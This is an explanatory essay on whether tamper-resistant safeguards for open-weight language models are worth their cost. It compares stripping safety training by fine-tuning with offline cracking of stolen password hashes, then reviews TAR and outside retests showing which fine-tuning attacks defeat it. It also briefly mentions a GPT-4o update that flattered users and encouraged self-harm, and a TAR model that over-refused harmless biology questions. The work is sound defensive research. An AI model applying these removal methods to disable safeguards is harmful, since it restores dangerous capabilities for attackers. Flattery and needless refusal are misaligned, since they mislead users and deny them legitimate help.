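# Is it worth raising the cost of removing safeguards from open-weight AI models?

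## Stolen password files and downloaded models

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Before release, developers usually add safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. But anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, which can disable the safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. Developers know of no way to prevent safeguard removal outright, so they have tried to make it more difficult, and it is an open question whether the added difficulty for attackers is worth the effort of creating it. Computer security specialists have faced a version of this question since the 1970s in protecting stored passwords.

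### What a download contains

Most of a model's parameters are weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the processing units of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. An algorithm sets these numbers by running examples through the network and adjusting the weights wherever the output is wrong. The first and largest round, pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or careful.

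Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, or a university might adapt one to a language with few written sources. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights in the same way as pre-training, but it involves far less training and so costs a tiny fraction as much.

Safety training is mostly fine-tuning too. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a model it released that year, describes three techniques. The developers collected prompts meant to provoke bad answers, and safe answers for the model to imitate. They trained a separate reward model to score safety and used its scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that strengthens the kind of output human raters prefer. They also generated answers with an instruction to be safe and responsible before the prompt, then fine-tuned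 the model on those answers without the instruction, so that the caution became part of the weights.

Training puts refusals into a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can use further training to remove them. Companies that run a model on their own computers add other protections, such as filters that screen requests and answers. A user who has downloaded the model can leave these filters out, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A technical safeguard therefore has to be in the weights to survive release.

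### Refusing and not knowing

A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it learned the material in pre-training and was then taught to decline in safety training, or because it never learned the material. The two cases can look much alike to the user, who gets nothing useful in either, but they respond differently to further training.

A model may be trained to refuse a virology question that has both medical and military uses, but its weights still contain the relevant knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and others that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of them. An attacker can therefore restore the ability by disturbing the wrapper, which takes much less training than teaching the model virology would. Researchers often measure this effort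 in training steps, each of which is one update of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that safeguards added after pre-training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

If the developer instead leaves the virology out of the pre-training text, an attacker can't recover it just by undoing later safety training. The attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which should take more work. O'Brien and colleagues tested this hypothesis by training models from scratch on filtered text.

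On the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, filtering whole fields of science out of the training data can build durable safeguards, but filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Some dangerous knowledge is also too useful to leave out. Attacking and defending computer systems require much the same skills, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open problem whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack without also limiting its ability to defend.

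"Unlearning" is a middle case, in which developers fine-tune a model to suppress knowledge it has already acquired. Bengio and colleagues judge that this has so far been hard to do robustly. A model may therefore appear to lack the knowledge in tests but still produce it after further training, as a model trained only to refuse would.

### The work factor

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so practical defences "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". On this view, tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, depends on how much work it takes to remove the safeguard.

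Security engineers have long called the effort needed to get around a protection its "work factor". In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) borrowed from analysts of physical security the principle of comparing this effort with a potential attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who has to type each one at a terminal, at a rate of one every ten seconds, needs about 53 days to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought such a password might be adequate in that setting. A large computer trying a million passwords per second finishes in under half a second. The strength of the same password therefore depends on who is attacking it and with what.

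They warned that the work factor applies "only imperfectly" to computer systems, a caveat people tend to omit when they repeat the definition. For many protections, nobody can calculate the work factor directly, because working through every possibility may get the attacker nowhere. The attacker then has to rely on an indirect route, such as a chance hardware failure or a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long the wait or search will take.

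This warning seems to apply mostly to safeguards in model weights too. Nobody can list every way of retraining a model, as an attacker can list every four-letter password. When researchers publish the cost of removing a safeguard, they report the cheapest method they tried. An attacker need pay no more than that, and may pay much less once somebody finds a better method. It is much harder for a defender to establish a minimum cost below which no attack can succeed.

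### Working offline

A well-run website stores hashes of its users' passwords rather than the passwords themselves. Tippe and Berner (2025) explain in *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* that a hash function turns a password into a fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly turn back. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and checks whether it matches the stored hash. Sites also add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing, so an attacker has to work on every account separately.

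Someone guessing passwords at a login page soon runs into a limit on attempts, but someone who has stolen the file of password hashes faces no such limit. The thief can guess a password, hash it and look for a match on their own machines, "at their own speed", as Srinivasan (2026) puts it in *ARMOR*. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, gives this speed as many billions of hashes per second, and for this reason asks for passwords orders of magnitude more complex than those that only have to resist online guessing. Srinivasan cites a cluster of 25 graphics processors that in 2012 could test 350 billion guesses per second against NTLM, an old Windows hash. At that rate, testing every possible password of eight lower-case letters takes about 0.6 seconds.

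The standard defence, which goes back to Morris and Thompson's password scheme for the Unix operating system, is to use a deliberately slow hash. This delays an honest user only briefly at login, but it delays a thief on every guess.

A closed model, which users reach only through the developer's service, resembles the login page. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot withdraw in the same way.

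Downloaded weights are like a stolen password file because an attacker can work on them offline. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) sees the core regulatory problem with open weights as people's ability to run, fine-tune and deploy a model locally without continuing to depend on a central provider. An attacker can try one removal method after another for months, returning to a clean copy whenever an attempt ruins the model. The developer can't see these attempts or lock the attacker out after repeated failures, and gets no alert when an attempt succeeds.

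Saltzer and Schroeder considered two possible remedies. One was "putting strings on information", or keeping some control over it after release, but in 1975 the computer systems that did this were rare and their mechanisms incomplete. The other was to settle for protections that at least record a break-in, like a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can open only by visibly damaging the cabinet. But copying a file and working on the copy damages nothing. The defender can only make each attempt take more work, and has to do so in advance. A website cannot make the hashes in a stolen file slower to compute, just as a developer cannot strengthen the safeguards in copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

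The parallel with password files fails at one point, because someone who downloads a model has no secret left to guess. Stolen hashes are of little use until a guess matches the password, which is kept elsewhere, usually in the user's head. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this arrangement under the name of open design: anyone may inspect the mechanism, and protection depends on a key that attackers lack. Open weights need no such key. The model runs as soon as it is downloaded, and the attacker's task is to change how it behaves or to add something it lacks. Even knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data is missing from the file rather than hidden in it, and much of it is still available in public text.

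An attacker removing safeguards from a downloaded model has no secret to guess, and so no match to confirm that the work is done. The developer also has no equivalent of password length to choose. A user can make a random password long enough to put it beyond the reach of any cracker, and can calculate by how much.

### What the extra cost buys

The first published price estimates for undoing safety training date from October 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, 2023) reported a cost of less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. For open weights, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported a budget of under $200. Meta had invested heavily in the safety training of the models it tested.

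Suppose a new defence had raised the cost of removal a hundredfold, from $200 to $20,000. That would stop someone who is merely curious but would hardly deter a well-funded criminal group. Whether to call that a success depends on two things that are easy to confuse.

One question is how much protection a defender gains by raising the attacker's costs further. In Tippe and Berner's simulations of password guessing, each increase in the cost of a guess added less protection than the last against an attacker who spends a fixed sum and accepts whatever it yields. Model weights may not follow the same curve, in part because removing a model's safeguards doesn't require guessing a secret.

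The other question is whether the protection justifies what the defender gives up. A website uses computing time and memory at every login. A model developer may need extra training, lose harmless documents to an overcautious filter and, with unlearning, lose some legitimate uses of the suppressed knowledge. A safeguard that resists all retraining might also get in the way of the law firm and the university, and the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons for releasing weights. The benefit is the harm avoided, which grows with what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that by October 2026 researchers were saying China's embrace of open weights was closing its gap with the United States.

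A defence that achieves little for the effort involved may still be worth having if that effort is small enough, and one that makes attacks many times more expensive may not be worth having if the burden falls on honest users.

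## What stronger password hashing buys

Researchers can measure both how much computing stronger password hashing adds to each login and how many accounts it protects from a thief who has the password file.

### Slow hashes

Salts protect against work a thief does in advance. Without them, a thief could hash every common password once, keep the results in a table and use it to look up hashes stolen from any site. The Unix scheme of the 1970s mixed a random salt into each user's hash, so two people with the same password almost always had different hashes, and a table made for one salt was useless for another.

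But the salt is stored beside the hash, so a thief who steals the file can still guess passwords one account at a time. Slow hashing, also called key-stretching, makes each guess take more computing resources, traditionally by running the password through the hash function many times.

The Unix designers fixed the number of repetitions at 25, which soon became too few as computers got faster. In *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*, Provos and Mazières (1999) pointed out that hardware keeps improving while the length and randomness of people's passwords stay the same. They designed bcrypt, a hash with a setting that administrators can raise as machines get faster. Each step doubles the computation. In the section *Design criteria for password schemes*, they argue that if users will tolerate a one-second delay, the hash can take up to one second, and that a much faster hash weakens security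 unnecessarily.

*Bcrypt at 25* (Provos, 2023) lists password-guessing speeds over the decades. In 1999, a cracking program could test 214,000 passwords a second against the old Unix hash, but only 62.5 against bcrypt at a setting of 5. In 2022, a single graphics card tested 6.3 billion a second against the Unix hash and 184,000 against bcrypt at the same setting. Provos warns that figures from different machines and programs may not be directly comparable. Taken at face value, they show that attacks on bcrypt at a fixed setting became about 2,900 times faster in 23 years. An administrator could offset that by raising the setting eleven or twelve steps, but users would notice slower logins unless the login server had sped up as much.

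### Making the attacker buy memory

The thief can use a different kind of machine from the website's. Percival, in *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* (2009), measures the cost of an attack in dollar-seconds, the price of the hardware multiplied by the time the attacker needs it. A chip designer can leave out most of what a general-purpose processor contains and fill the space with copies of one small hashing circuit. As circuits shrink, more copies fit on a chip for the same money, so the cost of an attack falls every year even if the website keeps adding repetitions to hold its login time constant.

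Percival's remedy was to make the circuit bigger. A memory-hard function uses almost as many memory locations as it performs operations, so each copy of the circuit needs a large amount of its own memory. Ordinary computers have plenty of memory, but it remains expensive on a specialised chip. If an ideal memory-hard function runs for twice as long, it also fills twice as much memory, so the attacker needs twice the hardware for twice the time, and each guess costs four times as much. Doubling the repetitions of bcrypt only doubles the attacker's cost. A defender who can't keep users waiting more than a second can therefore raise the attacker's cost much more with the same added delay by using a memory-hard function.

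Percival's own function is scrypt, first written for the backup service Tarsnap. Tarsnap's *The scrypt key derivation function* estimates that, with 2009 hardware, an attack on scrypt would cost about 4,000 times as much as one on bcrypt if each function took five seconds to compute. That advantage depends heavily on the computing time. In 2018, according to Provos's list, a rig of graphics cards made 1.4 million scrypt guesses a second but only 47,200 bcrypt guesses, presumably because scrypt was on a light setting.

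The defender's server also needs this memory for every login attempt, including mistyped passwords and floods of fake attempts. Argon2, which won an international password hashing competition in 2015, has an adjustable memory setting, and experts disagree about how high it should be. *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications*, the specification by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, gives 2,048 MiB (2 GiB) per hash as its first recommendation. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, suggests 46 MiB. A server with 64 GiB of free memory could check 32 logins at once at the higher setting and about 1,400 at the lower one.

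Provos thinks this is why bcrypt still appeals to the largest internet services, although Facebook has deployed scrypt with 16 MiB. Many smaller projects also limit the computing resources they use for hashing. Tippe and Berner extracted the Argon2 settings of 161 open-source projects and found 75 weaker than OWASP's guidance. Password managers and file-encryption programs did not use stronger settings than other applications.

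### A dollar per account

To find out what the extra memory achieves, Tippe and Berner simulated attackers who could spend $0.10, $1 or $20 on each account. At $1 per account, an attack on their main set of passwords would cost up to $16.4 million.

The simulation needs a price per guess. Password thieves don't publish what they spend, but cryptocurrency miners also compute hashes for money, and their rewards are public. Bitcoin miners use SHA-256, a fast hash with no memory requirement, which many older websites also used for passwords. Tippe and Berner divided the miners' rewards in February 2025 by the number of hashes the miners computed and got a price of $7.079 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hash.

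They estimated the cost of Argon2 from Monero, a currency whose mining algorithm needs about 2 GiB of memory and includes a variant of Argon2. They assumed that the full algorithm costs 100 times as much as Argon2 alone, so they divided its cost by 100. This gave $2.729 × 10⁻¹² for a hash at the 2,048 MiB setting. They also assumed that cost is proportional to memory, which makes a 46 MiB hash 44.5 times cheaper.

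The passwords came from a 2009 breach of RockYou, an online platform, that exposed 32.6 million of them in readable form. Tippe and Berner dropped those shorter than eight characters and scored the remaining 16.42 million with a program that recognises dictionary words, keyboard patterns and the like. It measures strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed. The median was 21.7 bits, or about 3.4 million guesses. To represent people under stricter password rules, they made a synthetic set by doubling every score, which raised the median to 43.4 bits, or roughly 12 trillion guesses. In an earlier study of complex password requirements, the average was 44.67 bits.

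These are the shares of accounts that the attacker opens:

| Hash | Guesses for $1 | Stronger set, $1 | Stronger set, $20 | RockYou, $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 88.31% | 91.85% | 99.83% |
| Argon2, 46 MiB | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 50.74% | 59.16% | 98.81% |
| Argon2, 2,048 MiB | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 38.92% | 48.69% | 96.89% |

The choice of hash hardly matters for the RockYou passwords. Even at the strongest setting, an attacker can make 370 billion guesses for a dollar, and half of the passwords take fewer than 3.4 million guesses to crack.

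In the stronger set, replacing SHA-256 with 46 MiB Argon2 reduces the share of accounts cracked by 37.57 percentage points. Adding another 2,002 MiB reduces it by only 11.82 more. The first upgrade protects about 140 times as many accounts per MiB as the second, which Tippe and Berner describe as diminishing returns for the defender.

The upgrades look more alike when measured by how much they multiply the attacker's cost. On Tippe and Berner's prices, the first makes each guess about 87,000 times as expensive, which is nearly five tenfold increases. The second makes it 44.5 times as expensive, or a little over one and a half tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase saves between 7 and 8 points with either upgrade, and about 6.5 points if the attacker has $20. Returns therefore stay roughly level per tenfold increase but diminish per dollar, so a defender who has to pay for the increases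 spends ten times as much on each further 7 points as on the last 7.

The level rate partly reflects how Tippe and Berner built the stronger set. They doubled the scores, which spreads the same passwords over twice as many orders of magnitude, so making each guess ten times harder protects fewer of them. The rate isn't level for RockYou, where the 87,000-fold increase saves 1.02 points and the 44.5-fold increase saves 1.92. The attacker starts with so many guesses to spare that most of the first increase has little effect.

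I would also treat the prices with caution.

Filling less memory also takes less time, so by Percival's accounting the cost of a 46 MiB hash might be closer to 1/2,000 than to 1/44.5 of the cost of a 2,048 MiB hash. The lower setting would then protect fewer accounts than the table shows, and the second upgrade would be worth more.

Tippe and Berner also estimated the price of Argon2 hashing on ordinary processors. Electricity alone, at five cents per kilowatt-hour, came to $4.17 × 10⁻⁷ per hash, about 150,000 times the mining-based price. They regard the mining-based price as deliberately pessimistic and realistic only for very resourceful attackers. If the higher price applies to the 2,048 MiB setting, as the comparison implies, a dollar buys about 2.4 million guesses. That is fewer than the median RockYou password needs, so more than half of the accounts would remain uncracked, compared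 with 3 in 100 at the mining-based price.

### Popular passwords go first

John D. Cook's blog post *Economics, power laws, and hacking* shows why making each guess take more computation has such a muted effect. Suppose the popularity of passwords follows a power law, with the nth most common one appearing in proportion to 1/n^0.7, and a thief has enough computing power to try the 1,000 most common passwords on every account. If the site then makes each guess take 1,000 times as much computation, the thief can try only the most common password. That password accounts for about 1/24 of the users whom the full thousand would have caught. The number of victims falls only about 24-fold because the thief gives up the least productive guesses.

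Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2018), in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, fitted a curve of this kind to real data. Yahoo! had released the password frequencies of 70 million users, without the passwords themselves and with a little noise to protect privacy. The share of accounts that fall within the first t guesses is close to

F(t) = y·t^r, with y = 0.0211 and r = 0.2166.

A thousand guesses open about 9% of accounts, and a million open about 42%.

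A fixed-budget attacker with B dollars per account, facing a cost of k dollars per guess, can make B/k guesses. The share of accounts lost is therefore

y(B/k)^r.

Multiplying k by ten multiplies this share by 10^−0.2166, which leaves about 61% of it. Each halving of the number of victims requires the defender to raise k roughly 25-fold. The exponent is small because people tend to choose the same passwords, a pattern that may have no counterpart in model weights.

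This curve differs somewhat from the one in the simulation. On this curve, a share of 60% would fall to 36%, 22% and 13% over three tenfold increases, so the savings shrink in percentage points as well as per dollar. In Tippe and Berner's stronger set, each tenfold increase leaves 85% to 89% of the earlier share. Part of the gap arises because doubling every password's bits squares the number of guesses the attacker needs, which halves r.

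With the Yahoo! figures, F(t) reaches 100% after about 55 million guesses, so in the model an attacker whose budget covers more than that takes every account. Raising k protects no accounts until B/k falls below about 55 million.

The curve is a rough fit at both ends. It implies that 2.1% of users choose the most popular password, while Bai and Blocki (2021), in *DAHash*, put the real figure at about 1%. Nobody can be sure that the rarest passwords follow the curve, since each appears only a few times in the data.

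### An attacker who can give up

The fixed-budget attacker spends one dollar on each account, whatever the account is worth. Blocki and colleagues instead model a rational attacker, who keeps guessing as long as the next guess is worth more than it costs.

Let v be the value of a cracked password. The attacker knows how popular each password is and tries them in order of popularity. If a share p(t) of users chose the t-th password, trying it brings in v·p(t) per account on average. It costs k, but only on the accounts that earlier guesses have failed to open. The attacker therefore carries on while

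v·p(t) ≥ k·(1 − F(t − 1)).

As the attack proceeds, each new password is rarer than the last, so the income from a guess falls. But fewer accounts remain to try it on, so the expense falls too. In the Yahoo! model, the balance is worst for the attacker after about 18 million guesses, when the attacker has cracked 78% of the accounts (1 − r). That guess is worthwhile only if v/k is at least 2.25 × 10⁷, meaning that one password is worth at least as much as 22.5 million guesses cost.

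Above this threshold, every guess is worth making, so the attacker cracks every password that fits the model. If a site doubles its hashing cost and v/k drops from 200 million to 100 million, the attacker spends more but cracks just as many passwords. Blocki and colleagues call key-stretching "useless" against such an attacker.

The same increase in hashing cost can be worthless or very effective, depending on where the defender starts. Under the paper's cost and reward formulas with the Yahoo! fit, the attacker profits most by cracking every account until v/k falls to about 18 million, and then by stopping at around 64% of accounts. (Between 18 and 22.5 million, some guesses lose money individually, but the last passwords more than make up for it.) The attacker stops at about half of the accounts when v/k is 10 million, and at about 23% when it is one million. The tenfold cost increase between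 those two points saves more than half of the remaining victims, compared with 39% against an attacker with a fixed budget.

The threshold differs between groups of users. Across ten sets of passwords, Blocki and colleagues calculated thresholds from 44,400 for a German dating site to 76 million for a Chinese programmers' forum.

### Four breaches

They then applied the model to four real thefts. In 2014 attackers took the password hashes of 500 million Yahoo! users, made with bcrypt at a setting the company has not disclosed. Dropbox lost about 68.7 million hashes, made with 256 repetitions of bcrypt. AshleyMadison, a dating site for affairs, lost nearly 40 million, made with 4,096 repetitions. The password manager LastPass used a different slow hash, PBKDF2, with 100,000 repetitions, ten times the minimum in NIST's 2017 guidance.

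Stolen passwords sold for between $4 and $30 in one study of black markets, and Yahoo! passwords for between $0.70 and $1.20 in a later one. Blocki and colleagues accounted for the fact that selling many passwords might lower the price, which reduced their lowest estimate to $0.28 and raised the Yahoo! threshold slightly, to 2.69 × 10⁷. They based the cost of hashing on Bitcoin rewards from 2013, about $7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hash.

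On these figures, a rational attacker won't give up on any password unless each guess costs at least about a millionth of a cent. A guess cost about 1/15 of that for LastPass passwords, 1/360 for AshleyMadison and 1/5,800 for Dropbox. LastPass did almost 400 times as much hashing per login as Dropbox, but in the model the extra hashing protected no more accounts.

Blocki and colleagues had no password data from Dropbox, AshleyMadison or LastPass, so they assumed that these companies' users choose passwords much as people do elsewhere. They also assumed that an attacker would build specialised chips and spread the expense over millions of accounts. The conclusion for Dropbox could hold even if any of these assumptions were far off. The conclusion for LastPass is less robust, and would be reversed if the price of passwords fell fifteenfold.

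The paper also gives a minimum for Yahoo! that doesn't depend on the fitted curve. If a password is worth at least the cost of 700 million guesses, a rational attacker cracks at least 51% of the passwords.

AshleyMadison hashed its passwords with a slow hash, but because of a programming error, it also hashed some of them with MD5, a fast hash. A group called CynoSure Prime noticed and used the MD5 hashes to crack about 11 million passwords in ten days.

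Repetition alone has become a weaker defense over time. The Bitcoin-based price of SHA-256 hashing that Tippe and Berner used for 2025 is about 10,000 times lower than the 2013 price. A site whose repeated SHA-256 hashing was exactly at the threshold in 2013 would have needed about 10,000 times as many repetitions to remain there in 2025.

Blocki and colleagues were much more optimistic about memory-hard functions. In their model, a tenth of a second of memory-hard hashing costs the attacker about 350 times as much as a tenth of a second of plain repeated hashing. If a password is worth $4, a memory-hard function can keep losses below 20% of accounts with a delay of under a second, while bcrypt or PBKDF2 would need more than 400 seconds. They recommend that standards stop allowing either of those two for passwords.

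This optimism depends on how much a memory-hard guess costs. Their formula puts a tenth of a second of hashing at roughly $2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per guess, while Tippe and Berner's mining-based price for 2,048 MiB Argon2 is about a million times lower. Differences between the functions can hardly explain so large a gap. At the mining price, even the strongest Argon2 setting is far above the Yahoo! threshold for a 28-cent password, so a rational attacker cracks every account. The same setting is well below the threshold and protects most accounts at the price Tippe and Berner measured on ordinary processors.

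### Spending on the accounts that can be saved

A server that uses the same amount of computation to hash every password wastes much of it. Bai and Blocki argue that no practical hash will stop a thief from trying the thousand most common passwords, so computation used to protect them is almost certainly wasted. The strongest passwords would survive with little help. Their scheme, DAHash, estimates a password's strength as the user types it and uses the most computation on passwords of middling strength, where making each guess harder might persuade the attacker to stop. The server doesn't store the difficulty it chose, since a thief could use it to identify weak accounts. In their tests, DAHash reduced the share of passwords cracked by up to 15% on observed password frequencies and up to 20% on a modelled distribution, within the same limit on the server's workload.

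*Cost-Asymmetric Memory Hard Password Hashing* (Bai, Blocki and Ameri, 2022) exploits another difference between the thief and the server: most of the thief's guesses are wrong, while most logins to the server use the correct password. The server picks a random running time for each account and doesn't record it. It can accept a correct password as soon as the hash matches, but it must run for the maximum time before rejecting a wrong one.

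Spreading the running times evenly can backfire, because a thief can run each guess for only a third of the maximum time. With a memory-hard function, each guess then costs a ninth as much but still succeeds a third as often. Bai and colleagues found cases in which a rational attacker would crack more passwords than before. They solved this by spacing the running times so that the attacker's cost, rather than the time, rises in equal steps. They proved that this version, with each running time equally likely, never increases the number of passwords cracked. In their tests, it reduced the share cracked by up to 10%.

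## TAR, a safeguard trained to survive fine-tuning

Model developers have no setting like bcrypt's that increases an attacker's work by a known amount, but some have looked for training that does a similar job. One attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer attacks the model repeatedly during training and adjusts its weights until the safeguard survives. A corrected version of the paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), made weaker claims.

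The method assumes an attacker who can change the weights freely but has limited computing power. Tamirisa and colleagues reason that nobody would spend a large fraction of the original training cost on removing a safeguard, because they could train a model without one for that money. The password studies also assume an attacker with a fixed budget, which here is counted in training steps.

### Attacking the model during training

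Tamirisa and colleagues modified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. They made versions that suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another version meant to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning.

To suppress knowledge, the developer first collects a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of text on subjects the model should still handle well. A language model turns each word into long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict the next word. In the first stage, the developer trains the model to produce random-looking numbers for text from the forget set, while ordinary training on the retain set preserves its other abilities. This stage alone lowered the biosecurity model's score on a multiple-choice test to 27.3%, about what guessing would give. But fine-tuning attacks raised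 the score to 61.6% on average, not far below the unprotected model's 70.5%.

The second stage is meant to make the suppression last. It consists of 750 rounds. In each one, the developer fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker might, and checks at several points how well the safeguard is holding. The developer then undoes the attack and changes the original weights in whatever direction would have made the safeguard hold better. Each round also includes training on the retain set, so that the model doesn't become resistant by becoming useless. Over all the rounds, the developer tries to minimise

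λ₁ × (safeguard failure after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of ability on the retain set),

where the two λs determine how much each goal counts.

An exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight affected every step of the attack, which is impractical for billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. This lets them find a change that would help the attacked model and apply it directly to the original model.

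The results depend heavily on how the developer measures the attacker's failure. An earlier method rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's errors rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell. TAR instead rewards the attacked model for being uncertain, with its predictions spread evenly over the vocabulary. By the end of training, this kept the attacker's errors high through all 64 steps. For refusals, which took 100 rounds, the measure was whether the attacked model still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer.

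Tamirisa and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 processors but don't report the hours or the price. Their training ran for 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps each. That makes 48,000 steps, or nearly 100 for each of the 500 steps in a typical test attack. The defender has to run this training only once per model, and can choose to simulate longer attacks. In an experiment with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations produced safeguards that held for longer. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the computation becomes a problem for larger models.

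### Protection and lost ability

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested the knowledge safeguards with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, repeating each three times. It measured the knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Guessing scores 25%. The paper measured general ability with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, leaving out subjects close to the suppressed one.

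| Suppressed subject | Score, unprotected | Score with TAR | Score with TAR after attacks (average) | General ability, unprotected | General ability with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With each of the four other methods in the comparison, the average biosecurity score after attacks was 61% or higher. But TAR lowered the model's general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points, far more than the others did.

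Averages also make the safeguard look stronger than it is, since a real attacker can choose the method that works best. Of the 26 attacks on the biosecurity model, 18 left its score at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%. The two highest scores came from a cheaper form of fine-tuning that the simulated attacks hadn't included. TAR did better in the other two subjects, where no attack raised the score above 38%.

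The developer can choose how much ability to give up by changing λ₁. At a value of 1, the biosecurity model lost 4.8 points of general ability, and its average score after attacks was 39.9%, some 30 points below the unprotected model's. Raising λ₁ to 4 reduced general ability by another 7.8 points but lowered the score after attacks by only 4.7 more. Each point of ability given up lowered that score by more than six points at first, but by only about 0.6 afterwards. Two settings are too few to establish a trend, but the results resemble the diminishing returns that Tippe and Berner found when they added memory to password hashing.

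TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model and 63.9% on the TAR model (the paper's text gives 61.7%). Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was less safe than the ordinary one, with 31.4% of attempts succeeding compared with 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

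People can still adapt a TAR model for some legitimate purposes. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its biosecurity score by only two. But if a user's data contains material like the forget set, as a biology department's easily could, the fine-tuned model may perform badly at everything.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The 2024 abstract describes safeguards that attackers cannot remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Tamirisa and colleagues ran 28 attacks, most of them for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. In the 2025 version, the abstract has "hundreds" instead of "thousands", and the standard attack was 500 steps.

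Outside testers had prompted part of this change. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks on the published biosecurity model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order in which the model sees its training examples. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Some reruns produced similar results, but the highest of the five scores exceeded 60% for every attack.

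Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem and traced it to a bug in the software that shuffled their data. The software used a default seed instead of the ones they chose, so the test attacks presented examples in the same orders as the simulated attacks in training. After they fixed the bug, the safeguard held for about 500 steps regardless of the order, but its performance at 1,000 steps depended on the order.

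Tamirisa and colleagues also found that their retain set contained a lot of forget-set material, so they had been training the first model to keep some of the knowledge they wanted to suppress. Qi and colleagues could raise that model's score from 25% to above 45% without fine-tuning, by presenting the questions in a different format. Tamirisa's team cleaned the data and trained a new model, which no longer had this weakness. But Qi and colleagues found the new model overly sensitive to harmless biology questions, and more willing than the original Llama to answer some harmful questions.

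The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training program instead of the original code, and small changes to the settings made them more reliable still. Even fine-tuning on the retain set, which shouldn't teach the model anything about the suppressed subject, restored much of its score on that subject, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

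Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which damages the model. If so, the obstacle is mainly at the start, and an attacker may get past it by training differently rather than for longer. Someone guessing a password has no such option, since each new guess takes as much work as the last.

They also criticise how Tamirisa and colleagues averaged their results. In the 2024 tests, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks used the same approach on the same data with different settings, so the average mostly reflected how well TAR resisted that approach. Only two of the attacks used the cheaper form of fine-tuning that defeated it.

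Most of these retests lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't directly contradict the revised claim about 500 steps. But the attack that reached 68% in the 2025 paper's own tests took only 500. TAR does make some attacks harder, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, but the results so far don't establish a minimum effort that every attack requires.

### TamperBench

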